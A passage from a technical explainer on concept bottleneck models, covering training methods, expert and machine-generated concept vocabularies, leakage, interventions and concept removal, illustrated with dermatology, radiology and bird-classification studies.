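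### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the encoder and the predictor. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concept labels from the images, while the predictor learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. The predictor receives the encoder's scores only once the model is in use.

In sequential training, developers train the encoder first and then train the predictor on the encoder's scores. This lets the predictor adapt to the scores the encoder typically produces. If the encoder tends to give real veils 0.7 and everything else 0.2, the predictor learns to treat 0.2 as "no veil".

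Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise a combined error over all the training examples:

∑ [ *L<sub>Y</sub>*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + *λ* ∑<sub>*j*</sub> *L<sub>C</sub>*(*g<sub>j</sub>*(*x*), *c<sub>j</sub>*) ]

*L<sub>Y</sub>* is the error on the class, *L<sub>C</sub>* is the error on one concept, and *λ* is the weight given to the concept errors. Suppose a small change to the encoder would lower the class error by 0.05 but raise the concept errors by 0.10. With *λ* = 1, the combined error would rise by 0.05, so training would avoid the change. With *λ* = 0.01, it would fall by 0.049, so training would make the change. A small *λ* therefore allows the scores to differ from their labels where that helps to predict the class. As *λ* approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as *λ* grows, the result approaches that of sequential training.

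Koh and colleagues used *λ* = 1 for knee x-rays and 0.01 for birds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same values and reports that its results depend heavily on them. JOEL, Feedzai's fraud model, is also a jointly trained bottleneck, with *λ* = 1.

The training method matters most when an expert intervenes by replacing a score with the true value. An independently trained predictor has learned from true values, but one trained sequentially or jointly has learned only from the encoder's scores, so a corrected value may be unlike anything in its training. In Koh and colleagues' bird models, the sequential and joint predictors received raw scores with no upper or lower limit, so no particular number meant "certainly present". The researchers therefore used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

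### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues' experiments date from 2020 and used networks that are now old, but researchers still compare later work with the results. The knee models used ten signs to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, and the bird models used 112 attributes to identify 200 species. The knee column gives the root mean square error, which is roughly the size of a typical mistake, measured in grades.

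| Model | Knees: error in grades | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the knee task. On the bird task it lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points, and the joint model did best because it could adjust the concepts to suit the task. The bottlenecks also detected the concepts better than a linear probe on the ordinary network did, getting about 3 per cent of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 9 per cent for the probe. If experts can name their concepts in advance, training a model to predict them seems better than looking for them afterwards.

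To simulate interventions, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly less accurate than the other bottlenecks before any corrections but the most accurate after all ten. A joint knee model trained with *λ* = 0.01 became slightly worse when it received the true concepts, because its concept scores no longer matched them well. Interventions also helped less when the knee predictor was linear than when it was a small neural network, which is a drawback because linear predictors are the easiest to read. The researchers could not explain this difference.

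The way the labels were recorded probably exaggerates these gains. Every photograph of a bird species had the same labels, so each correction also gave the model a clue to the species. In the knee data, radiologists recorded most of the signs only for patients who had reached at least grade 2 on the original scale in one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. Correcting a bone-spur score to zero could therefore also indicate to the model that the patient had never had clear arthritis.

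The researchers also left out eight signs, including cysts, that were absent from at least 95 per cent of the training x-rays. The model had too few examples to learn them from, and including them made the grades less accurate. The model's explanations therefore never mention a cyst, even when one is obvious on the x-ray.

Concepts can also reduce the number of training examples a model needs. With about a quarter of the knee data, the sequential bottleneck did as well as the ordinary network did with all of it. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified linear case. As the number of training examples grows, they show that

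(excess error of the bottleneck) / (excess error of the ordinary model) ≤ ((*k*/*d*)*σ<sub>Y</sub>*<sup>2</sup> + *σ<sub>C</sub>*<sup>2</sup>) / (*σ<sub>Y</sub>*<sup>2</sup> + *σ<sub>C</sub>*<sup>2</sup>)

Excess error is the error above the unavoidable minimum. *k* is the number of concepts, *d* is the number of input features, and *σ<sub>Y</sub>*<sup>2</sup> and *σ<sub>C</sub>*<sup>2</sup> measure the noise in the target and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input features and four times as much noise in the target as in the concepts, the bound is (0.01 × 4 + 1) / (4 + 1), or about 0.21. This is a best case because it assumes the concepts contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the target.

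In a final experiment on misleading backgrounds, the researchers pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 63 per cent of the species wrong and the joint bottleneck 48 per cent. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the encoder was trained on it against many backgrounds and was less likely to associate it with any one of them.

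### XpertXAI and the radiologist's list

The concepts in Koh and colleagues' study came with the data. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) asked a consultant radiologist to supply the concepts. Their model, XpertXAI, sorts chest x-rays into six classes. The radiologist read a random sample of reports for each class, highlighted the phrases that matter for the diagnosis, and grouped phrases with the same meaning. Listing the concepts took about 20 minutes.

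| Target class | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Healthy | Unremarkable |
| Lung cancer | Mass, nodule, irregular hilum (the root of the lung), adenopathy (swollen lymph nodes), irregular parenchyma (lung tissue) |
| Pneumonia | Pneumonitis, consolidation, infection, opacities |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | Effusion, fluid, costophrenic angle, meniscus sign |
| Cardiomegaly | Enlarged heart |
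| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | Absent lung markings, irregular diaphragm |

Software then searched the written reports for these phrases, ignoring negated mentions, to produce the concept labels without taking more of the radiologist's time. The full collection had 35,893 x-rays with reports. The lung cancer concepts are more informative to a doctor than some of the others, which are hardly simpler than the class they support. For example, cardiomegaly means an enlarged heart, so explaining "cardiomegaly" by "enlarged heart" only repeats the diagnosis.

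Rafferty and colleagues trained the encoder and the predictor independently and tried three kinds of predictor. They compared the resulting models with InceptionV3, an ordinary image network of the same type as their encoder, and with XCBs, bottleneck models that learn their own concepts from the reports without an expert.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI, decision tree | 0.866 | 0.832 | 0.892 |
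| XCBs | 0.792 | 0.821 | 0.766 |
| XpertXAI, support vector machine | 0.782 | 0.656 | 0.843 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.740 | 0.555 | 0.731 |
| XpertXAI, small neural network | 0.688 | 0.722 | 0.639 |

The decision tree version came first on every measure, but the F1 scores may be unreliable. In four of the five rows, F1 is higher than the midpoint of precision and recall, which is impossible if all three are averaged over the classes in the same way. The large lead over InceptionV3 may mean that InceptionV3 was a weak baseline, since Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks were at best slightly better than the ordinary network on ordinary test images. The choice of predictor also mattered a great deal, since the same concepts gave lower recall than InceptionV3 when used with a small neural network.

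The researchers then compared explanations. LIME and SHAP, two common methods, hide parts of an image and measure how the output changes, while Grad-CAM uses gradients to produce a heat map. The three methods highlighted largely different pixels when applied to InceptionV3. Radiologists had drawn boxes around the abnormalities in 921 x-rays from another collection, and the highlighted pixels often fell outside the boxes.

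CXR-LLaVA, a model that writes reports and answers questions about x-rays, was sensitive to wording. It usually reported no finding when asked whether anything in a healthy x-ray indicated lung cancer, but when asked which features indicated lung cancer, it often described disease that wasn't there.

Rafferty and colleagues measured how well the concepts in the models' written explanations matched those in the radiologists' reports. XpertXAI had an F1 score of 0.842, XCBs 0.799 and CXR-LLaVA 0.658. The comparison favoured XpertXAI because it had trained on exactly the concepts used for scoring and its explanations listed only its top two concepts. Explanations from XCBs listed five, which gave them more chances of false positives.

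Finally, a radiologist with over ten years' experience rated the explanations for 60 x-rays, 40 of them showing cancer, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM mostly received 0, often because they highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. CXR-LLaVA did fairly well on healthy x-rays but often missed small nodules and masses in those showing cancer. XCBs received many scores of 2 or 3 for the cancers but reported false findings on the healthy x-rays. XpertXAI received 3 for every healthy x-ray and for most of the cancers. The radiologist's only complaint was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules.

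This is good evidence that a short list from an expert produces explanations that a radiologist finds sensible. But it comes from a single rater, who almost certainly knew which explanations were heat maps and which were lists of clinical terms. The ratings also measure whether an explanation fits the patient, not whether it describes the model. A heat map that highlights the area outside the lungs would deserve its 0 for clinical relevance, but it may accurately show that the network bases its decision on that area, which would be a useful warning.

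### Concept lists from language models

Many recent concept bottleneck models don't use experts. Developers give a language model the class names and ask for typical features of each class, and a vision-language model such as CLIP then scores how well every image matches every feature. This takes very little work, but it can produce a bottleneck in which the concepts make no difference.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain why. In many of these models a fixed image network first turns the picture into a list of numbers *z*. A linear layer *W<sub>c</sub>* turns *z* into concept scores, and another linear layer *W<sub>f</sub>* turns the scores into classes. Two linear steps in a row amount to one:

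*W<sub>f</sub>*(*W<sub>c</sub>* *z*) = (*W<sub>f</sub>* *W<sub>c</sub>*) *z* = *W* *z*

If the list of concepts is long enough, the model can compute anything a linear classifier could compute directly from *z*, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues tested this on pictures from 100 classes by replacing the concepts with random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. Accuracy stayed above 85 per cent, although the model's explanations used irrelevant terms such as "jurisprudentes".

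When they put a non-linear step between *z* and the scores, switching from relevant concepts to random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points. The names now mattered, though the model with meaningless concepts was still far better than guessing. The random list had 2,500 entries, more than the 2,048 numbers the image network used to describe each picture, so no information had to be lost. An expert's short list offers some protection because ten scores can't hold that much information.

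Interventions are also less dependable with automated lists of concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested several kinds of bottleneck on an artificial task with pictures of robots. Most became more accurate when someone corrected their values for an ideal set of concepts, but corrections with automated sets could make them less accurate.

### AnyBottle

In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) choose concepts by their usefulness and name them last. They start with a sparse autoencoder, which supplies thousands of unnamed features, and an ordinary classifier, the "teacher". The bottleneck begins empty and gains one feature per round. The program finds the images on which the bottleneck differs most from the teacher, and the parts of those images that influence the teacher but not yet the bottleneck. Features active in those parts become candidates.

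To pick one, the program works out how much of the teacher's output the current features leave unexplained. It calls this remainder *R* and scores each candidate *j* by

*s<sub>j</sub>* = ‖*c<sub>j</sub>*<sup>T</sup>*R*‖ / ‖*c<sub>j</sub>*‖

where *c<sub>j</sub>* lists the feature's strength in every image. Suppose there are three images and one class, and the remainders are 0.6, 0.5 and 0. A feature active only in the first two images scores 1.1 / √2, or 0.78. A feature active in all three scores 1.1 / √3, or 0.64, because it is also active where nothing needs explaining. The program adds the winner, retrains the predictor and starts again. It stops when the bottleneck is about as accurate as the teacher or when further features no longer help.

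In the last round of training, the program repeatedly hides all but the first few features, so that the predictor learns to work with any number of them. Easy pictures then need fewer features than difficult ones. Two were enough to identify a gorilla in an easy picture with over 90 per cent confidence, while a difficult picture of a polar bear needed 14 for 95 per cent. An automated agent proposes names for the chosen features by testing what activates them, and Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names.

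The bottleneck matched or beat its teacher on four of six image collections and came within two percentage points on the other two. On the skin-lesion collection, which has seven types of lesion, it needed 135 concepts to reach 90 per cent of its own final accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98 per cent. On the three easiest collections, it needed 27 or fewer to reach 90 per cent. Stammer and colleagues attribute the difference to the skin-lesion collection's difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak teacher. A dermatologist works with perhaps a dozen signs, so several hundred machine-made concepts are a poor substitute, even if each has a sensible name.

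The method also copies the teacher's faults. If the teacher relies on a ruler in the photograph, a feature for rulers will reduce disagreement with the teacher and enter the bottleneck. Stammer and colleagues accept this and argue that a bad feature is easier to spot in a short list. That is an advantage over a dermatologist's list, which would probably leave out rulers. But the bottleneck can't include a feature that the autoencoder hasn't found, and the autoencoder may well miss a rare sign.

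### Grouping concepts into a hierarchy

An ordinary concept bottleneck computes the class directly from the concept scores. CHOQOLATE, the method of Kazmierczak and colleagues, adds a level in between. CLIP scores the concepts, the first layer combines the scores into a few nodes (eight in the main experiments), and the second layer computes the class from the nodes. CLIP tends to give related concepts similar scores, and the method is designed to handle this by treating those concepts as a group.

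Each node combines its concept scores *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>, … with a formula called a 2-additive Choquet integral:

node = ∑<sub>*j*</sub> *a<sub>j</sub>* *u<sub>j</sub>* + ∑<sub>*j*<*l*</sub> [ *b<sub>jl</sub>* min(*u<sub>j</sub>*, *u<sub>l</sub>*) + *c<sub>jl</sub>* max(*u<sub>j</sub>*, *u<sub>l</sub>*) ]

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The minimum is high only if both concepts are present, and the maximum is high if either is. For example, a node could have "ear" at 0.8 and "muzzle" at 0.4, with individual weights of 0.3 and 0.2, and weights of 0.4 for the minimum and 0.1 for the maximum. Its value would be 0.24 + 0.08 + 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.56. A concept's share in a node is its own weight plus half of every pair weight that involves it, which gives 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 for "ear" and 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 for "muzzle".

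The program learns which concepts to group together without being told. When trained to separate cats, dogs and cars, it formed one node from "ear", "muzzle" and "torso" and another from "bodywork", "license plate" and "engine". Kazmierczak and colleagues compared it with other methods on four datasets, limiting every method to eight nodes or their equivalent, and its accuracy ranked first or second. Eight nodes were far too few for 200 bird species, and it identified only 34 per cent of them.

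A user can also delete a concept after training by setting all its weights to zero and rescaling the rest. In a standard test where waterbirds usually appear against water and land birds against land, deleting the background concepts raised accuracy on the group the model classified least accurately from 47 to 68 per cent, although the result varied by about ten points between runs. The method works only if the user knows which concepts to delete and the vocabulary includes them.

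The hierarchy follows the correlations in CLIP's scores and may differ from the expert's. "Regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" could easily end up in one node, although the difference between them is what matters to a dermatologist. Because no weight is negative, an explanation can include only concepts that are present, so it can't give the absence of a veil as a reason that a lesion is probably benign. The number of weights in each node is the square of the number of concepts, about 51,000 for the 226 bird concepts. This rules out very large vocabularies but wouldn't be a problem for an expert's list of twenty.

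### How accurate bottlenecks are now

Knab and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A bottleneck model can match or even beat an ordinary network if its concepts capture all the information in the input that is relevant to the class, as early models with full concept labels sometimes did. Accuracy falls if the concepts leave some of that information out. Developers can recover it by adding concepts or using a more complex predictor, but this makes the explanation harder to follow. Many papers report accuracy without accounting for the number of concepts, which favours models that use more of them.

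The gap varied widely in experiments by Tapli and colleagues. They used language-model concepts, included the non-linear step, and trained the predictor partly to imitate a linear classifier working directly from *z*. With a strong recent image network, their best bottleneck classified 96.1 per cent of the pictures from 100 classes correctly, against 96.6 per cent for the direct classifier. With an older network, on photographs of 365 kinds of place, the figures were 35.4 and 47.3 per cent. On everyday objects, a bottleneck now loses almost no accuracy. There is less evidence for specialist fields, and little for those that don't rely on images, such as fraud detection, because over 80 per cent of the works Knab and colleagues reviewed used only images.

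### What the explanation guarantees

A strict bottleneck guarantees that the input affects the decision only through the concept scores. Saliency maps and concept activation vectors don't guarantee this. If the predictor is also linear, anyone can calculate how a change to one score would affect the output. The guarantee fails if developers add a side channel that lets other information bypass the concepts, or if the predictor receives more than the scores that the user sees.

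The guarantee doesn't cover the concepts' names. If a developer renamed "blue-white veil" to "ruler", the model would make the same decisions. Only the encoder's training connects a score to its name, and the encoder may have learned to produce the right score from the wrong evidence. Researchers call it leakage when scores carry information about the class that isn't part of the concepts' meaning.

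*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined where the bird models' accuracy comes from. The labels copied from each species match the annotators' records for individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time. Koh and colleagues' models matched the copied labels about 97 per cent of the time, which suggests that they often relied on recognising the species. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the annotators' records alone, the best identified 37.5 per cent of species, while Koh and colleagues' joint model identified 80 per cent. Part of that gap comes from mistakes by the crowd workers, only one of whom made each record, and from detail that a yes-or-no label can't express.

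They also tested which parts of the image the scores depend on. In a model that had to compute each score from a small patch of the image, the encoder often used the bird's head to score concepts about its body, wings and tail. In a concept embedding model, a popular variant, covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed the concept's score.

Such scores also undermine interventions. Suppose the clinic's encoder gives a high "blue-white veil" score to any lesion that looks like a melanoma overall. The predictor then learns to treat that score as general evidence of melanoma. When the dermatologist sets it to 0 because she sees glare and no veil, she also removes evidence she did not mean to question, and the model may call a dangerous lesion benign. The clinic can check for this first by covering the veil in photographs that clearly show one. If the score stays high, the encoder is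 using something other than the veil.

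## Finding and repairing gaps in the vocabulary

If a melanoma and a benign lesion have the same concept values, a strict concept bottleneck must misclassify at least one of them. The vocabulary is then incomplete, and the clinic can calculate from its own labels how much accuracy the model loses as a result.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Suppose the clinic has labelled 100 lesions for two concepts:

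| Irregular streaks | Blue-white veil | Melanomas | Benign lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 18 | 2 |
| Yes | No | 12 | 8 |
| No | Yes | 6 | 4 |
| No | No | 4 | 46 |

The best a model can do with these concepts is to give every lesion in a row that row's more common class. For *n* lesions,

ceiling = (1/*n*) ∑<sub>rows</sub> max(melanomas, benign lesions) = (18 + 12 + 6 + 46) / 100 = 82%

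The second row accounts for eight of the 18 errors. If 11 of its 12 melanomas have several colours, but only one of its eight benign lesions does, adding "several colours" to the vocabulary splits the row in two. The number of correct answers in the row then rises from 12 to 18, which raises the ceiling to 88 per cent.

This count is unreliable for long vocabularies. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, so most lesions would each have a unique combination, and the ceiling would be close to 100 per cent whatever the concepts were. It's safer to train a simple classifier on the true concept labels and measure its accuracy on new lesions.

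Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, compare that kind of accuracy with the accuracy of the model they want to explain:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

If an ordinary network classifies 90 per cent of the lesions correctly and guessing gets 50 per cent, the two-concept vocabulary scores 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.8. Adding the third concept raises this to 0.95. In Yeh and colleagues' version, a small extra network turns the concept scores back into activations, which the rest of the original network uses to classify.

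A complete vocabulary can still explain very little. For a classifier of film reviews, four automatically discovered concepts had a completeness of 0.97, but the most frequent words in the passages closest to one concept included "not", "movie" and "too".

A single missing concept can also make the others useless. In the earlier fraud example, a payment was suspicious if exactly one of the customer and the device was new. If each is new half the time, independently of the other, knowing only whether the customer is new predicts suspicious payments no better than guessing. Completeness is 0 with either concept alone and 1 with both. Yeh and colleagues score each concept by its average gain in completeness over every order in which the concepts could be added. Both concepts here score 0.5. A test that adds one concept at a time and keeps only those that increase completeness would reject both.

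*Measuring What Matters* shows that a gap in the vocabulary can reduce a model's accuracy, using an artificial task of sorting robots into two types. The type depended partly on whether the feet were pointy or flat, but the vocabulary listed only the six foot shapes in the training pictures. In testing, 40 per cent of the robots had one of four new shapes. Even after someone had corrected every concept, the bottleneck was right on only 77 per cent of the robots with new shapes, against 92 per cent of the rest. With "pointy or flat" as a concept, the figures were 91 and 93 per cent. Fine-grained concepts alone can therefore fail on variants that nobody has seen yet, so a vocabulary should also keep the broad concept that covers them.

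### Going back to the expert

The clinic can use the mixed rows in the table for a second session with the dermatologist. Beginning with the row that causes the most errors, it shows her melanomas beside benign lesions from the same row and asks what differs. She can answer this more easily than a general question about how she recognises melanoma, because the lesions already match on everything she has named. If the concepts have graded scores, the clinic can pair lesions that have very similar scores but different diagnoses.

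If the expert answers "several colours", she defines that concept with examples and near misses, as in the first elicitation, and then labels it on other lesions without seeing their diagnoses. The concept stays in the vocabulary if it raises the ceiling on lesions that weren't in the session.

Sometimes she will see no difference. One of the labels may be wrong, or the diagnosis may depend on something outside the photograph, such as the patient's age. But if an ordinary network can correctly separate new lesions from the same row, the photographs do contain a difference that she hasn't named.

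Software can also suggest concepts to add. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), the expert picks a proposed concept that makes sense to her, and the program looks for others that predict the class well in combination with it. She repeats this until the model is accurate and interpretable enough. Choosing from proposals takes less effort than comparing cases, but limits her to concepts the program can find.

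### Adding dimensions without names

Developers can also fill the gap without finding out what is missing. A hybrid bottleneck gives the predictor some extra outputs *z* that have no names or concept labels:

*y* = *f*(*c*, *z*)

During training, the model can use *z* for anything that helps predict the class. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A strict bottleneck identified 47.6 per cent of the species, while a hybrid with 500 unnamed outputs identified 73.3 per cent.

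Letting information beyond the listed concepts reach the predictor doesn't always help with new cases. *Measuring What Matters* tested three designs that do this in the robot task, and none did better than an ordinary network when the set of foot shapes was incomplete. One of them, a concept embedding model, had encoded whether the unfamiliar feet were pointy, and a probe trained on robots with those feet could detect this with 99 per cent accuracy. But a probe trained on the familiar feet was only 30 to 90 per cent accurate, so a predictor trained on familiar robots probably couldn't detect it reliably either.

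### How scores leak

Unnamed outputs are a deliberate route around the concepts. Leakage can also happen without one, because a score between 0 and 1 has room for more than a yes or no. Suppose half of all lesions have a veil, half are melanomas, and the two are unrelated. An encoder might produce these scores for "blue-white veil":

| | Melanoma | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Veil present | 0.9 | 0.7 |
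| Veil absent | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, every concept prediction is correct. But a decision tree can also read the diagnosis from the score, since 0.9 and 0.3 always mean melanoma. In the notation of information theory, *I*(*A*; *B*) is the number of bits that knowing *A* provides about *B*. Here the true concept *c* provides nothing about the class, while the score *ĉ* provides one full bit:

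*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) = 1 > *I*(*c*; *y*) = 0

Leakage between concepts has a similar definition, with a second concept in place of the class.

Intervening on such a score can do harm even when the expert and the model agree. If the dermatologist confirms that a benign lesion has a veil, the veil's score rises from 0.7 to 1. The tree has learned that scores above 0.8 mean melanoma, so it wrongly changes its diagnosis to melanoma.

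That suggests a test that needs no expert, which is to replace each score with the model's own yes-or-no answer and see whether accuracy falls. *Measuring What Matters* did this with vocabularies that software had chosen or labelled. The replacement changed none of the model's answers, but accuracy dropped about as much as it did when the researchers entered the true values. In the standard bottleneck with labels from CLIP, entering all the true values lowered accuracy from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent. With human-style vocabularies and accurate labels, every design gained more accuracy from the true values than from its own yes-or-no answers.

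Another test is to give concepts meaningless names, like the random strings that Tapli and colleagues used. De Santis and colleagues used random words to test a method that looks for each concept only in images of the classes that concept is supposed to describe. The method nearly matched an ordinary network on the birds while using only one or two concepts per decision. A concept marked present in only one species is almost a label for that species, whatever its name. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers searched every image for every concept.

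Developers can remedy this by labeling concepts without reference to the class, training the predictor on true concept values, passing it only yes-or-no answers, or limiting how many concepts contribute to each decision. All of these tend to reduce accuracy when the vocabulary is incomplete, because they block information that the named concepts don't contain. Yes-or-no answers also discard legitimate uncertainty, such as a score of 0.5 for a blurred veil.

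### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate, and few people will use it. What matters is whether experts can still correct the model. The paper calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the unnamed part *R* of the model's representation contains everything in the input *X* that bears on the class *Y* and is missing from the concepts *C*:

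*I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*)

The second, localisation, is that the information about each named concept sits in the component that an intervention changes.

To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training error that measures the error on the class when every concept is set to its true value. The predictor then has to learn to use corrected concepts together with the unnamed outputs. Large hybrid bottlenecks barely responded to corrections without this term, but with it they improved steadily as more concepts were corrected.

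The hybrid also scored much like the strict bottleneck on the usual measures of interpretability. It detected the 22 concepts almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.937 against 0.939. On average, 4.3 of the hybrid's five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were also in the strict model's top five. Two strict models trained from different starting points shared 4.5, and a hybrid without the extra term shared only 2.0 with the strict model.

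The top five weights are weak evidence about the explanation as a whole, because 500 small weights can add up to a large influence. The hybrid was right on at least a quarter of the photographs where the strict model was wrong, and its named concepts probably can't explain why. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with the same vocabulary could explain no more and would be less accurate. This is fair if the unnamed outputs have picked up real signs of the species, but they could equally have picked up a ruler or a background. The paper sets this danger aside as a problem of neural networks in general, though avoiding it may be a clinic's main reason to want a bottleneck.

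The claim about corrections also needed revising. The position paper already accepted that its two conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, because these also depend on the predictor. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

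A correction can make the prediction worse because it changes *c* but not *z*. Suppose the encoder often misses veils under glare, and an unnamed output detects glare. The predictor may then learn that "no veil, but glare" often means melanoma. When the dermatologist enters the missing veil, the predictor receives "veil and glare", a combination that was rare in its training data.

Experts also rarely correct everything. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrids on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term, correcting all 50 reduced the average error. Yet 91.2 per cent of the sequences passed through a point where the error was higher than before any correction. The researchers added a penalty for each harmful step,

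max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)

and this reduced the share to 51.4 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy. The rises were small to begin with. The worst point in a sequence was on average 0.0054 above the starting error, and the penalty cut this to 0.0004. Harm was more common when the vocabulary left out more of what determines the species, so adding real concepts should help here too.

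Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, let a correction change the unnamed outputs as well. Their model learns how the concepts and the unnamed outputs vary together. In the simplest case, with one of each, the standard rule for such an update is

change in *z* = (covariance of *z* and *c* / variance of *c*) × change in *c*

If the covariance is 0.1 and the variance 0.2, raising a veil score from 0.2 to 1 raises *z* by 0.4. The method reportedly achieved better accuracy than competing methods on several tasks with incomplete vocabularies, and corrections remained effective.

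### Removing a concept the model should not use

A vocabulary can also contain concepts that don't belong, especially if software compiled it. A dermatologist who finds "ruler" among the reasons for a diagnosis will want to remove it. She could set its score to zero for one patient, but the model would use it again for the next. Deleting the concept may not be enough either, because other concepts may carry the same information, and a model that relied heavily on rulers may have learned little about diagnostic signs such as streaks.

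*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes CBDebug, a method for retraining a model after concepts are removed from it. The expert only has to mark each concept as "keep" or "remove". CBDebug then uses the model's scores for the removed concepts to estimate which training images contain them, so nobody has to label the images for those concepts.

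Next it gives more weight to images that break the unwanted pattern. Suppose half the training pictures show waterbirds and half show land birds, and 95 per cent of each appear against their usual background. The program makes a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, which removes any link between bird and background. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability *η* that an example comes from the shuffled copy, and weights each image by

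*u* = *η* / (1 − *η*)

Waterbirds on water make up 47.5 per cent of the real data and 25 per cent of the shuffled data, so their weight is 25 / 47.5, or about 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up only 2.5 per cent of the real data, so their weight is 25 / 2.5, or 10. After weighting, the background no longer predicts the bird. Finally, the program pastes or blends pictures of the unwanted concepts into some of the low-weight images without changing the class label. For example, it may add bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water.

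Six people each reviewed the concepts of two kinds of model on two image collections with misleading cues. One kind used 100 to 200 image patches as concepts, and the other used 10 to 30 text phrases. The table shows each model's accuracy on its worst group, such as waterbirds on land.

| | Patches: birds | Patches: MetaShift | Phrases: birds | Phrases: MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
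| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removing concepts without retraining made the phrase models worse, probably because their lists were short and few concepts remained. Models retrained in the ordinary way still relied on the background through other concepts. For example, after people had removed concepts such as "forest", "bamboo" became one of the five most important concepts for land birds. With CBDebug, the five most important concepts for each class were all features of the birds. The largest gain, for the phrase models on the bird data, is also the least certain because results varied by about 16 points between runs.

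Enouen and Galhotra also let a language model choose which concepts to remove. On skin lesions, this raised the AUC from 0.39, worse than guessing, to 0.58, still far too low for a clinic. On celebrities' faces, accuracy for the worst group rose from 8.7 to 51.3 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.7 per cent. The method removes a concept for every class at once, so it can't remove one that is misleading for melanoma and keep it for another diagnosis where it is useful.

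Experts can mistakenly remove a concept that matters. In the robot task, knees mattered but looked irrelevant because both types of robot could have them, and the encoder detected them no better than chance. *Measuring What Matters* tested a rule that forced their weight to zero. Accuracy before corrections rose, so the change would have passed an ordinary check. But knees were the concept that most often needed correcting, and without them, correcting every concept improved accuracy by only one or two points instead of about eight.

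### Concepts that the model has and experts lack

A dermatologist may see no difference between two lesions that a network reliably tells apart. The network may then have learned a concept that no expert has named. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can learn such concepts from AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself.

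When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares possible continuations. The researchers looked for a direction *v* in its activations that was stronger in the continuation it preferred than in those it rejected:

minimise ∑ |*v<sub>i</sub>*| such that *v* · *z*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sup>−</sup> at every step

Here *z*<sup>+</sup> and *z*<sup>−</sup> are the activations for the preferred and rejected continuations, and the minimum keeps the direction simple. The method used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favours advanced ideas.

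Most of the directions were not useful for teaching. To test each concept, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves in new ones. Requiring that this student had rarely chosen those moves before training eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. A novelty test removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, keeping only concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce better than patterns from human games.

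Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

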